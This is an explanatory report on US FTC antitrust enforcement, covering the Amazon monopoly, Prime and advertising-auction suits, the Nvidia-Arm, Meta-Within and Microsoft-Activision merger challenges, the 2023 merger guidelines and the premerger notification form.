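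Amazon's software scans the web for lower prices. When it finds a seller's product for less on another site, Amazon can remove the seller from the "Buy Box", the part of a product page where shoppers click to order. About 98% of Amazon's sales go through that box, according to the FTC (Publishers Weekly, 2023). Amazon can also push the seller far down its search results. The FTC says some especially important sellers still have a version of the old clause in their contracts and risk expulsion if they break it.

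This could affect prices on other sites. Suppose a seller makes a lamp for $12. Amazon's fees, including delivery and advertising, take half the price, which is close to the share the FTC alleges. Selling through a smaller site costs 20% of the price. To earn $8 on each lamp, the seller has to charge $40 on Amazon but only $25 on the smaller site.

| Seller's prices | Lamps sold on Amazon | Lamps sold on the smaller site | Monthly profit |
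|---|---|---|---|
| $40 on Amazon, $25 on the smaller site, no penalty | 900 | 300 | $9,600 |
| The same prices, but Amazon removes the seller from the Buy Box | 90 | 300 | $3,120 |
| $25 on both | 2,000 | 300 | $3,400 |
| $40 on both | 900 | 50 | $8,200 |

Once Amazon penalizes the lower price, the seller does best by charging $40 on both sites, so shoppers on the smaller site pay $15 more. That site can't bring the price back down by cutting its fee, because the seller would still lose the Buy Box by charging less than $40 there. If Amazon raised its fees to 55%, the seller would need to charge about $44 on Amazon to earn the same $8, and would have to raise its price on the smaller site as well.

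The harm comes from combining the penalty with high fees. If Amazon took only 20%, the seller could charge $25 on both sites and the penalty would change nothing. The FTC therefore has to show that Amazon charges sellers more than its rivals do for a comparable service. The 50% figure isn't enough to prove this, because it includes advertising and delivery, some of which sellers would have to buy anyway.

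Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). A shop has reason not to promote an offer that its customers can beat elsewhere. But the policy helps shoppers only if sellers respond by lowering their prices on Amazon rather than raising them on other sites. The FTC and the states say sellers mostly raised prices on other sites, and they put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

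Amazon also sells goods itself, and these made up 40% of the units sold on its site in the second quarter of 2023. The FTC alleges that Amazon prices them with an algorithm meant to deter other shops from discounting. If Amazon immediately matches every price cut, a rival gains few customers by cutting and may stop discounting. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, the Amazon executive Jeff Wilke believed the algorithm had worked as he envisioned. This pricing is harder to establish as an antitrust violation than the penalties on sellers, because the law usually treats matching competitors' lower prices as desirable competition.

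### Prime and Amazon's warehouses

Sellers who want their products to qualify for Prime must generally pay Amazon to store, pack and ship them. Many would rather use an independent company that could fill orders from Amazon, Walmart and their own websites from one inventory. That company could lower its costs as its volume grew, and sellers would find it easier to leave Amazon. The FTC argues that Amazon's requirement prevents this and so keeps rival marketplaces short of sellers.

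The FTC's most useful evidence may be a period in which Amazon relaxed the rule. According to the complaint, shoppers and sellers liked the change, but Amazon reversed it after seeing a threat to its market power. Amazon could answer that a late parcel damages Prime's reputation whoever delivers it, so how well independent companies performed during that period should matter at trial. Amazon has warned that losing in court could force it to charge more for Prime or ship more slowly, according to ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*.

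### Project Nessie

Project Nessie was an algorithm that raised Amazon's prices on products where it predicted that other online shops would follow. Amazon might, for instance, raise a $20 book to $22 and keep the new price once competitors had matched it. The FTC says Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit, according to Fortune (2023). Amazon's estimate for 2018, which the complaint quotes, was $334 million, including nearly $57 million from books.

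Amazon describes Nessie differently. According to Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, a spokesman said it was meant to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. He said Amazon tried it on some products for a few years, found that it didn't work as intended, and scrapped it. The $334 million estimate is hard to reconcile with Nessie having failed, at least as a source of profit.

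Whether Nessie was illegal is less clear. Monopolization requires shutting out competitors, which Nessie did not do, since other shops could earn more by following Amazon's increases. American law also generally lets a company raise its prices in the hope that competitors will follow, provided they have not agreed to do so. The FTC instead challenges Nessie as an unfair method of competition under Section 5. This claim is the part of the suit closest to the broad reading of Section 5 in Khan's 2022 policy statement.

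Nessie could also raise the timing problem that defeated the FTC in the Meta case. The agency sued Amazon under Section 13(b) too, and an algorithm that Amazon scrapped years ago is not a current violation. The FTC answers that Amazon turned Nessie off when it faced outside scrutiny and back on when it thought nobody was watching, so it might do so again. Judge Boasberg's ruling in the Meta case does not bind Chun. The Buy Box and Prime claims are less vulnerable to the timing problem because they concern practices that the FTC says continue.

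### A more conventional case than Khan's article

Khan's 2017 article warned about Amazon's low prices, whereas the suit she brought as chair accuses Amazon of keeping prices high. The suit does not allege predatory pricing, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that Amazon sold below cost or recouped its losses, and Judge Chun could rule for the agency without departing from the consumer welfare standard.

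The change from Khan's article to the FTC's complaint is clearest on price matching. The article treated Amazon's automatic response to Quidsi's diaper prices as a way to drive out one rival. The complaint objects to automatic matching because it discourages other shops from cutting prices at all. The FTC still has to explain why shoppers would be better off if Amazon matched fewer discounts.

Much of Khan's argument about conflicts of interest reappeared in the FTC's complaint. The FTC accused Amazon of favouring its own products in search results over ones it knew to be better, and of filling the results with ads that sellers had little choice but to buy. It presented these practices mainly as examples of what Amazon could do with monopoly power. Khan's article had proposed structural remedies, but the FTC asked more generally for an order to stop the illegal conduct and restore competition.

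### Amazon's defence and the long wait for trial

Amazon's central defence is that the FTC has defined its markets too narrowly. In a 2023 statement quoted in Justia's *FTC and 17 States File Antitrust Lawsuit Against Amazon*, the company called itself "just a piece of a massive and robust retail market" and said that sellers have many ways to reach customers. The FTC's superstore market excludes physical Walmart stores, for example, though a shopper can buy a toaster there.

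The same kind of defence worked for Meta, but the FTC has an easier task here. Amazon's goods and services have prices, so economists can study what shoppers and sellers do when those prices rise. In its complaint, the FTC alleges that Amazon repeatedly raised its charges to sellers while its power grew, and quotes a seller who said they had "nowhere else to go". If the data confirm this, they would be stronger evidence than anything the FTC had about Facebook's quality.

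Amazon has raised a further objection in a similar suit that California brought in 2022. It argues that Walmart, Target and Costco set their own prices, so Amazon cannot be responsible for what they charge, according to MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026). This is a serious objection when the claim is about goods those companies sell themselves, but it is weaker for outside merchants who sell on both Amazon and another marketplace, since those merchants set both prices and Amazon can penalize them directly.

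Chun let the federal case proceed in an order unsealed in October 2024, which Fortune (2024) called a major defeat for Amazon. By then 18 states and Puerto Rico had joined the FTC. According to *Judge greenlights FTC's antitrust suit against Amazon* (Feiner, 2024), the judge agreed with Amazon that some state-law claims could not go forward. The ruling did not test the evidence, because at that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are true.

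Chun first scheduled the trial for October 2026, then moved it to February 9, 2027, over Amazon's objection, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*. In December 2025 both sides asked for about seven more weeks because of that autumn's government shutdown, which led to the March date. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a later dispute between them over whether to postpone the federal trial after a California judge called a January start for the state's case unrealistic. As of November 30, 2026, the trial was still due to begin on March 29. Each side had just answered the other's last major pretrial requests, and replies were due on December 23.

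The FTC has pressed the case hard under its Republican leadership. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* records that in February 2026 the FTC asked Chun to assume that Amazon had hidden evidence by using the messaging app Signal, which can delete messages automatically. The accusation involved Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and its general counsel, David Zapolsky. Amazon replied that it had hidden nothing and that using Signal was never a regular business practice. In July, Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal communications, and said it needed to review others again.

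### The Prime settlement

Khan's FTC had already sued Amazon in June 2023, three months before the monopoly suit. It accused the company of signing people up for Prime without their proper consent and making it hard to cancel. The case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to disclose the important terms of a subscription before they collect a customer's billing information.

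Days before the trial in September 2025, the FTC won a ruling that Amazon had broken that law by asking for billing information too early, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). Amazon settled soon after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, refund $1.5 billion to customers, give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easier.

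The FTC could obtain money in this case because it did not rely on Section 13(b) alone. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* also invoked sections of the FTC Act that authorize penalties and compensation for certain violations. The monopoly suit offers no comparable way to obtain a large payment under federal law. Its importance depends on whether Chun orders Amazon to change how it does business.

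The $2.5 billion settlement was large for the FTC but small for Amazon, whose advertising business alone brought in $68.6 billion in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). At that rate, advertising brings in $2.5 billion about every two weeks.

### The suit over advertising auctions

The FTC and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising business on August 31, 2026. They allege that Amazon overcharged advertisers by $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026). The case concerns the sponsored products in Amazon's search results. Companies bid for these placements and pay when a shopper clicks.

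Amazon told advertisers that it ran a second-price auction, the FTC says. In such an auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. The FTC alleges that in 2019 Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", its own estimate of what the place was worth, and used it to raise the amount the winner paid. Suppose that two equally relevant ads compete and their owners bid $3 and $2 for a click:

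| Soft reserve price | What the winner pays per click |
|---|---|
| None | $2.01 |
| $2.60 | $2.60 |
| $3.50 | $3.00 |

The last row shows how a soft reserve differs from an ordinary one. An ordinary reserve price of $3.50 would rule out the $3 bid, but with a soft reserve the advertiser wins and pays the full $3. The FTC says that winners of these auctions paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024.

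The type of auction matters because it affects how much a careful advertiser bids. An advertiser who values a click at $3 can safely bid $3 in a second-price auction, since the price depends on the next-highest bid. If winners pay their own bids, the same advertiser will try $2.80, then $2.60, to find the lowest bid that still wins. The FTC argues that Amazon concealed the change to stop advertisers from doing this. It quotes one internal document on the "downward spiral" of lower bids expected if advertisers found out, and another in which the soft reserve is called an "invented auction participant". In November, the FTC and the states revealed a further allegation that Amazon had raised some prices by up to 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

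Amazon confirms that it uses soft reserves but denies deceiving anyone. It says reserves are common in the industry and that no advertiser pays more than its bid. Since 2018, the page where advertisers set their bids has described a bid as the maximum they could pay. Amazon concedes that some training materials contained old or simplified explanations, but says few people saw them. Three of the training courses had 1,849 enrolments between them.

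Amazon says it introduced soft reserves because it had begun to favour relevant ads over high bids. In 2024 about 92% of the sponsored products it selected did not have the highest bid. Winning bids fell, and Amazon thought its best ad placements were selling for too little. It adds that advertisers respond to results rather than to descriptions of an auction. From 2019 to 2024 the average price of a click only kept pace with inflation, and from 2021 to 2025 the share of clicks that led to a sale rose by 24%.

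As The Next Web points out, advertisers may have got better value and still have received inaccurate information about prices. Amazon's statement about maximum bids also doesn't settle the main question, because a bid is the maximum in both kinds of auction. Amazon's figures support part of the FTC's account. The company says the average winning bid fell by half between 2019 and 2024. If the price of a click stayed level after inflation, winners were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids by 2024.

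The falling bids could also help Amazon, since advertisers misled into bidding too much might have been expected to keep their bids high. But Amazon attributes the fall to its greater emphasis on relevance, so the fall doesn't prove that advertisers understood the pricing. The outcome will probably depend on whether advertisers would have bid less if they had known about the soft reserve. The internal prediction of a downward spiral suggests they would have, though Amazon says stray emails don't represent a team's view.

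The FTC has a weaker case that shoppers were harmed. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that advertisers had largely passed the cost on to consumers. Amazon replies that the FTC's own estimate of damages assumes advertisers passed on nothing, and that any compensation would go to them. The FTC can win even if shoppers weren't harmed, provided it proves that Amazon deceived advertisers. It also doesn't have to define a market or prove a monopoly, the step on which its case against Meta failed.

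### Why the Amazon cases survived

The simplest explanation for why the Republican commission kept the monopoly suit is that it never depended on Khan's more controversial ideas. The suit accuses Amazon of raising prices for shoppers and fees for small businesses, which Republicans can oppose without accepting the New Brandeis view of economic power. The case had also survived Amazon's motion to dismiss by the time Khan left, and dropping it would have meant abandoning years of work on an investigation that began in Trump's first term.

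The states gave the FTC another reason to continue, because they are plaintiffs in their own right and could have gone on without the agency. The coalition in the advertising suit also crosses party lines, with Florida and Louisiana alongside California and New York. Ferguson presented that suit as the work of "the FTC under President Trump", and it shows that his commission was willing to start a major case against Amazon as well as continue an inherited one. The suit alleges deception, though, and policing deception is a more traditional part of the agency's work than breaking up monopolies.

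The FTC has continued the monopoly suit but may not seek the remedies Khan might have wanted. In April 2026 Chun ordered the agency to respond to Amazon's request for a list of possible remedies. The two sides could still settle before or during the trial, as they did over Prime.

Sellers have seen little benefit so far. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, reports complaints from sellers that Amazon's fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued, and that the company now holds some of their earnings for days or weeks longer. Knox is a critic of Amazon and relies partly on individual sellers' accounts, but Amazon does hold some earnings longer. Three years after the complaint, no ruling in the federal case requires Amazon to change how it treats sellers who charge less elsewhere.

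## Technology mergers: Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the new merger rules

Breaking up a company years after a merger is hard, as the Instagram case showed. Khan's FTC also tried to stop technology deals before they closed, when the legal test is easier to meet. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm, but Meta and Microsoft defeated the agency in court and completed their deals. Khan rewrote the merger guidelines with the Justice Department and lengthened the form that companies file before they merge. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the longer form in February 2026.

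Most merger cases concern direct competitors, whose market shares a judge can measure. These three deals were harder to assess because the FTC had to predict what each buyer would do after the deal, or would have done without it. Nvidia and Microsoft were each buying a company whose products their rivals needed, and Meta was buying an app maker it might otherwise have competed with.

### Nvidia and Arm

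Arm is a British company that designs processor technology and licenses it to other companies that build chips around it. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. In December 2021 the FTC's four commissioners, two from each party, voted unanimously to sue.

Several of Arm's customers competed with Nvidia. The FTC alleged that the merger would give Nvidia the means and incentive to withhold technology those companies relied on. Antitrust lawyers call this foreclosure, the usual objection to a vertical merger, in which a company buys a supplier or customer.

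An independent Arm has little reason to favour one chipmaker, because it earns royalties whoever sells the chip. Suppose Arm collects $2 per chip and Nvidia makes $100 on each chip it sells. If Nvidia owned Arm and delayed a new design, causing rivals to sell 1,000 fewer chips, Arm would lose $2,000 in royalties. The delay would still be profitable if at least 21 of those 1,000 buyers chose an Nvidia chip instead. According to Fortune (2021), the FTC expected the merger to cause harm in cars, cloud computing and data centre networking.

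Nvidia and SoftBank called off the sale in February 2022, before any judge had ruled on the theory, citing "significant regulatory challenges" (Davis, 2022, *NVIDIA terminates planned acquisition of Arm*). The FTC then dismissed its complaint. Holly Vedova, who ran the agency's competition bureau, said it was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger during litigation (FTC). In *Nvidia-Arm Deal Showcases FTC’s New View on Vertical Mergers* (2022), the American Economic Liberties Project's research director credited Khan's commission with changing how the government treats such deals.

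Khan's FTC can claim only part of the credit for stopping Nvidia's purchase of Arm. Rancour and Sunshine (2021) pointed out in *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* that European and British regulators were already investigating the deal when the FTC sued. Any of them could have stopped it. Because the companies abandoned the deal before a trial, the FTC also gained no precedent for its next vertical merger case.

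### Meta and Within

Within Unlimited made Supernatural, a virtual-reality (VR) fitness app that offered daily workouts with trainers for $18.99 a month. In October 2021, Meta, whose Quest headsets run the app, agreed to buy the company. The FTC sued in July 2022 and asked Edward Davila, a federal district judge in California, to halt the deal.

Meta had no app in the market the FTC defined, so the agency relied on two theories of potential competition. It argued mainly that Meta would have launched its own fitness app if it could not buy Within, giving users a strong alternative to Supernatural. It also argued that the mere possibility of Meta entering the market had kept existing app makers competitive.

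In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc*, Davila (2023) accepted much of this. He agreed that VR apps designed for structured workouts formed their own market, although Within said it competed with everything from gyms to YouTube videos. These apps drew older users and more women than other VR apps did, and exercise bikes could not offer the same immersive setting.

Davila was less persuaded by a survey by the FTC's economist. More than two dozen of its 150 respondents said they regularly used all 27 fitness products listed. But he didn't need the survey, because courts can also define a market from practical signs such as distinct customers, unusual product features and the way companies describe their own business.

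The market was also highly concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. The market's HHI was 6,917, of which about 6,790 came from Supernatural's 82.4% share of revenue. At the time, the government considered a market highly concentrated if its HHI was above 2,500.

Meta's lawyers called the theory of lost future competition a "dead-letter doctrine" because the Supreme Court had never fully endorsed it. Davila applied it anyway, citing several appeals courts that had done so. Meta also wanted him to require "clear proof" that it would have entered the market, but he instead required a "reasonable probability", which he understood as noticeably more than 50%.

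The FTC could not meet even that standard. Meta had spent more than $12.4 billion on VR in its latest fiscal year and had plenty of engineers, but it lacked a studio for filming workouts and people who could design them. Its motive for making its own fitness app was also less clear than the FTC supposed, because popular fitness apps help Meta sell headsets no matter who makes the apps.

The agency's main evidence was a proposal to turn Beat Saber, Meta's popular rhythm game, into a fitness app with the exercise company Peloton. A Meta director thought of it in February 2021 while riding his Peloton bike. The next month he got a $23,500 quote for a consultant to study the idea, but he never commissioned the study. Davila found no further discussion of the proposal until June, after Meta had begun pursuing Within.

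Some of the director's colleagues had doubted the idea from the start. Meta had wanted a fitness version of Beat Saber since it bought the game's maker in 2019, but had never got one. When Meta heard that Apple might buy Within, it sped up its own acquisition plans.

A weakness in Davila's reasoning is that a company that can buy the market leader has little need to plan its own product, so the absence of a plan is poor evidence of what it would have done if it couldn't buy. Davila saw part of this problem and warned that requiring a company's plans to have reached a particular stage would reward executives who rushed into mergers without exploring alternatives. But he would not infer from Meta's money and enthusiasm alone that it would eventually have entered the market.

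The FTC had also narrowed its own case. The law allows the government to argue that a would-be competitor could have entered a market by buying a small company and building it up, and Meta's staff had considered buying a company other than Within. The FTC never made that argument, so Davila considered only whether Meta would have built its own app.

Davila refused the injunction on January 31, 2023, and the FTC did not appeal, according to Wilson Sonsini's *So Much Potential (Competition), So Little "Available Feasible Means"* (2023). The FTC dropped its administrative case on February 24 (e-Competitions, 2023), and Meta completed the purchase the same month.

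Some of Khan's supporters saw progress in the defeat. Slaiman, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that the doctrine of potential competition was now stronger because a modern court had applied it to a technology company. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) also noted that Davila had accepted both theories as valid if properly proven. But other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, and the law firm Baker Botts thought the case showed how much evidence is needed to prove these theories. The FTC lost even though Davila had accepted its market definition, the issue on which it later lost the Instagram case.

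### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the Call of Duty games, for $69 billion. The FTC opened an administrative case that December and went to federal court in June 2023 because it feared the companies were about to close the deal.

The FTC's main concern was that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, would keep Call of Duty from Sony's PlayStation or give PlayStation an inferior version. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Ruling Offers an Antitrust Playbook for Vertical Deals*, the agency also alleged harm to two younger businesses: subscriptions to libraries of games, and cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a remote server and streams to the player.

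Microsoft could clearly have withheld the game, but the FTC also had to show that doing so would be worthwhile. Suppose Microsoft earns $50 a year from each of 100 people who play Call of Duty on a PlayStation, and would earn $200 a year from each one who moved to an Xbox. Withdrawing the game would lose Microsoft $5,000 a year, so at least 25 players would have to switch for it to break even. A company trying to win market share might accept a loss for a while, as Khan had argued about Amazon, but the FTC would still have to support that prediction.

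Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the injunction on July 10, 2023. She accepted the FTC's definition of the console market for the purposes of her decision but found that Microsoft was unlikely to withhold Call of Duty. Microsoft had offered Sony a ten-year commitment to keep the series on PlayStation, agreed to bring it to Nintendo, and signed contracts with several cloud gaming services. The FTC's economist had modelled the financial trade-off of withholding the game, but Corley did not find his assumptions convincing.

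The FTC appealed, and Microsoft closed the deal in October 2023 while the appeal was pending. In May 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Corley's decision in an opinion by Judge Daniel Collins (*FTC v. Microsoft Corp*, 2025). The court found that Corley had applied the correct legal standards and had not relied on clearly mistaken facts (Fortes, *Microsoft prevails in US FTC appeal over Activision Blizzard deal*, 2025). The FTC, by then under Ferguson, dropped its administrative case later that month.

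This loss did the FTC more legal damage than the one over Within, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges in California and Washington state, where many of the largest technology companies are based. Mintz's *Judge Denies FTC's Motion for Preliminary Injunction in Microsoft's Acquisition of Activision* (2023) counts it as the government's fourth recent defeat on a vertical theory. The litigation was also expensive. A *Motion to Extend Deadline* (2025) filed at the FTC quotes the appeals court's description of nearly a million documents and 30 depositions, on top of the original investigation.

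Khan's defenders could cite Corley's own ruling, which said that scrutiny of the deal had worked because Microsoft had promised in writing, in public and in court to keep Call of Duty on PlayStation. Britain's competition regulator had also put pressure on Microsoft by prohibiting the deal over concerns about cloud gaming. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Foreclosure Theory “Foreclosed”* (2023) recounts that the regulator agreed to pause Microsoft's appeal shortly after Corley ruled. It approved a revised deal after Microsoft agreed to sell another publisher, Ubisoft, the streaming rights to Activision's games outside Europe.

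Call of Duty has stayed on PlayStation, so the FTC's main prediction has not come true. But in July 2024 Microsoft raised the price of the top tier of Game Pass, its games subscription, from $17 to $20 a month, and the FTC told the appeals court that this was the kind of harm it had feared. The price rise alone doesn't prove harm, because Microsoft was also about to add new Call of Duty games to the subscription, which made it more valuable.

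Under Ferguson, the FTC has switched to challenging mergers only in federal court, and he has warned companies against resisting the change, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. In the Microsoft case, the agency had kept its administrative complaint open for almost two years after Corley refused to stop the deal.

### The 2023 merger guidelines

Merger guidelines explain how the FTC and the Justice Department decide which deals to challenge. They do not bind judges, but judges often consult them, as Davila did when he decided that the VR fitness market was highly concentrated. The two agencies began revising them in January 2022, published a draft in July 2023 and issued the final version that December. The Congressional Research Service (2024) saw the new guidelines as a sign of a more aggressive approach.

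The easiest change to measure concerns horizontal mergers. Take a market in which six companies have shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%:

| | Calculation | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 | 1,850 |
| After the two smallest companies merge | 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 400 | 2,050 |

The merger raises the HHI by 200, because the two companies, with 10% of the market each, contributed a total of 200, and the combined company, with 20%, contributes 400. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies would presume this merger is harmful because it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Under the 2010 guidelines, that presumption required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200, and this merger meets neither condition.

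The companies can rebut the presumption by showing that new competitors would enter the market or that the shares give a misleading picture of it. In this example they would have a reasonable case, since the merged company would be no larger than two of its rivals and smaller than the leader.

The agencies also presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. This rule applies when a company with 28% of the market buys one with 3%, even if dozens of small competitors share the rest. The merged company would have 31%, and the HHI would rise by 168 points (twice 28 times 3).

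Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* argues that the agencies have abandoned consumer welfare for an outdated approach based on market shares. The 1,800 and 100 thresholds date from the Reagan administration's 1982 guidelines, which were more lenient than the policy of the 1960s. The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 partly because they had seldom challenged deals near the old ones. The lower thresholds therefore matter only if the agencies now challenge such deals and judges agree with them.

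The rest of the guidelines draws more on Khan's ideas. According to the law firm Dechert, its concerns include mergers that entrench a dominant company, eliminate a potential competitor or harm workers. Dechert also lists series of small acquisitions, which the FTC had used as an example in its 2022 policy statement.

Critics objected that the agencies were trying to revive theories that had just failed in court. *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, notes that some of the guidelines resemble arguments that judges had recently rejected. The criticism is fair for vertical mergers but less so for potential competition, since Davila had accepted that theory and rejected only the evidence. The new guidelines would probably not have changed the result in either case, because Davila already thought the market was concentrated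 and Corley's decision depended on Microsoft's incentives.

Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to replace the guidelines, which an all-Democratic commission had approved. In February 2025 Ferguson announced that they would stay in force because businesses and courts needed stability between administrations. The acting head of the Antitrust Division told his staff the same, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. In October 2025 Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* cautioned that Ferguson might keep the text without using its more novel theories, and that it was too early to tell how much the guidelines would change judges' analysis.

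The FTC was still using the merger guidelines in January 2026, when one of its lawyers said they helped the agency assess AI mergers in a volatile market (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). The next month the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance for competitors that work together. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes this as a replacement for a document the agencies had withdrawn at the end of the Biden administration, not for the merger guidelines.

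### The premerger form

Khan had less lasting success with the premerger form. In June 2023 the FTC proposed what she described as the first "top-to-bottom review" of it since Congress created the system in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*. With the old form, the agency's staff had to work out much of how a deal might affect competition themselves during the 30-day waiting period.

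The original proposal would have required companies to hand over drafts that their officers or directors had seen, and data on where their employees lived and worked, so that the agencies could check for harm to workers (A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster*). After objections from business and from the Republican commissioners, the FTC dropped the request for labour data and narrowed other demands. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for the final rule in October 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. It required companies to describe in writing where they competed and which products they supplied to each other's rivals.

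The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule in court, and on February 12, 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck it down. The FTC itself said the new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). The law allows the agency to demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger is illegal, and Kernodle held that the FTC had not shown that its new requirements met that standard.

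The FTC objected that Kernodle had set an impossible test by requiring evidence of an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented, as WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) explains. An agency will struggle to identify deals it missed because it lacked information, but it can look back at mergers that turned out badly and ask whether a better form would have alerted it to the problem. Since the burden falls on every company that files and the agencies challenge only a small fraction of deals, it seems reasonable to ask for some evidence of this kind.

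An appeals court refused to keep the new form in force while it considered the case, and the old one returned on March 19 (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, *What's Old Is New Again*, 2026). Within a week the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public for suggestions about a new form. In May the appeals court granted the FTC's request to pause the case until the end of the year (Haynes Boone, *HSR Update*, 2026). The agencies told the court they aimed to publish any new proposal by then (Paul, Weiss, *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review*, 2026).

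DLA Piper (2026) reports that Ferguson supports a longer form in principle but has said that this one could "be improved". Even a proposal made soon would need public comment and a final vote, so companies will probably use the old form well into 2027. Neither version applies to deals that companies do not have to report, which matters because AI companies have used investments and hiring agreements in place of mergers.

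### Wins in other industries

The FTC did better outside technology, particularly late in Khan's term. In December 2023 a judge blocked the healthcare data company IQVIA from buying an advertising business. In 2024 judges stopped the owner of Coach from buying the owner of Michael Kors, and the supermarket chain Kroger from buying its competitor Albertsons. The gene-sequencing company Illumina had to give up Grail, which develops cancer tests. An appeals court found a legal error in the FTC's order against that vertical merger, but accepted most of the agency's reasoning about foreclosure. The FTC lost a different vertical case in January 2025, days after Khan left, when a judge allowed the mattress maker Tempur Sealy to buy the retailer Mattress Firm.

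The fashion and supermarket cases concerned direct competitors, and both deals exceeded the 2010 and 2023 concentration thresholds. They show that Khan's staff could win large trials, but not that judges had accepted her new approach to mergers. Her best court result on a vertical deal was Illumina. That company supplied essential equipment to Grail's competitors, which had no obvious alternative, whereas PlayStation had plenty of other games.

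Khan said in 2022 that she did not measure success by a perfect record in court. She argued that an agency that wins every case is probably bringing too few, and that a loss can show Congress where the law is weak. Her critics answered that bad cases set bad precedents and use up staff time. Both criticisms apply to the Microsoft case, in which the FTC spent more than two years defending a prediction that Microsoft's contracts gave it reason to doubt. The Within case used fewer resources and produced a usable opinion.

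### Did the FTC deter mergers?

Court results leave out the deals that companies abandoned or never proposed. In their annual reports, the FTC and the Justice Department count a challenge whenever they sue, reach a settlement or cause the parties to abandon or restructure a deal. They counted 50 in fiscal year 2022 and 28 in 2023. The number of mergers that companies reported fell almost as steeply, so they challenged about 1.6% of reported deals in each year. Dechert found that the agencies also completed unusually few significant investigations in the first three quarters of 2023, despite fears that enforcement would increase.

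| Fiscal year (from October) | Mergers reported | Chair of the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,152 | Khan |
| 2023 | 1,805 | Khan |
| 2024 | 2,031 | Khan |
| 2025 | 2,006 | Khan until January 2025, then Ferguson |
| 2026 | 2,555 (preliminary) | Ferguson |

The fall in reported deals in 2023 may reflect higher interest rates rather than deterrence. Rates rose from near zero to above 5% between early 2022 and mid-2023, which made acquisitions more expensive to finance. Companies had reported far more deals in 2022, when Khan was already in charge and had made her intentions clear, and reports did not rise in the fiscal year in which she left.

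The increase came a year later. The preliminary figures in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) may be revised down, since the final count for 2025 was about 4.5% below the preliminary one. A similar revision would still leave 2026 more than a fifth above 2025. Ferguson's approach may have encouraged some of those deals, but strong economic growth and the return of the shorter form halfway through the year may have done so too.

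These totals could also hide a change in which deals companies attempt. If Khan discouraged only the largest technology companies from buying competitors, the loss of a few dozen deals would barely change a total of 2,000. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare those companies' acquisitions with similar ones by buyers who had less reason to fear the FTC.

### Startups that hope for a buyer

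Khan's critics also argued that blocking acquisitions would hurt startups, because many founders and investors expect to make their money by selling to a larger company. Testimony in the Within case supports the premise about how founders and investors expect to make money. Witnesses told Davila that makers of VR apps accepted losses to grow and attract a buyer, and one said that being acquired was the dream of almost every startup.

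Economic research supports part of the critics' argument. In a 2017 working paper, *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World*, Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that investors put more money into startups after periods with many mergers, and less after American states passed laws that made takeovers harder. But a startup can usually sell to many companies, and Khan's FTC objected mainly to purchases by dominant ones.

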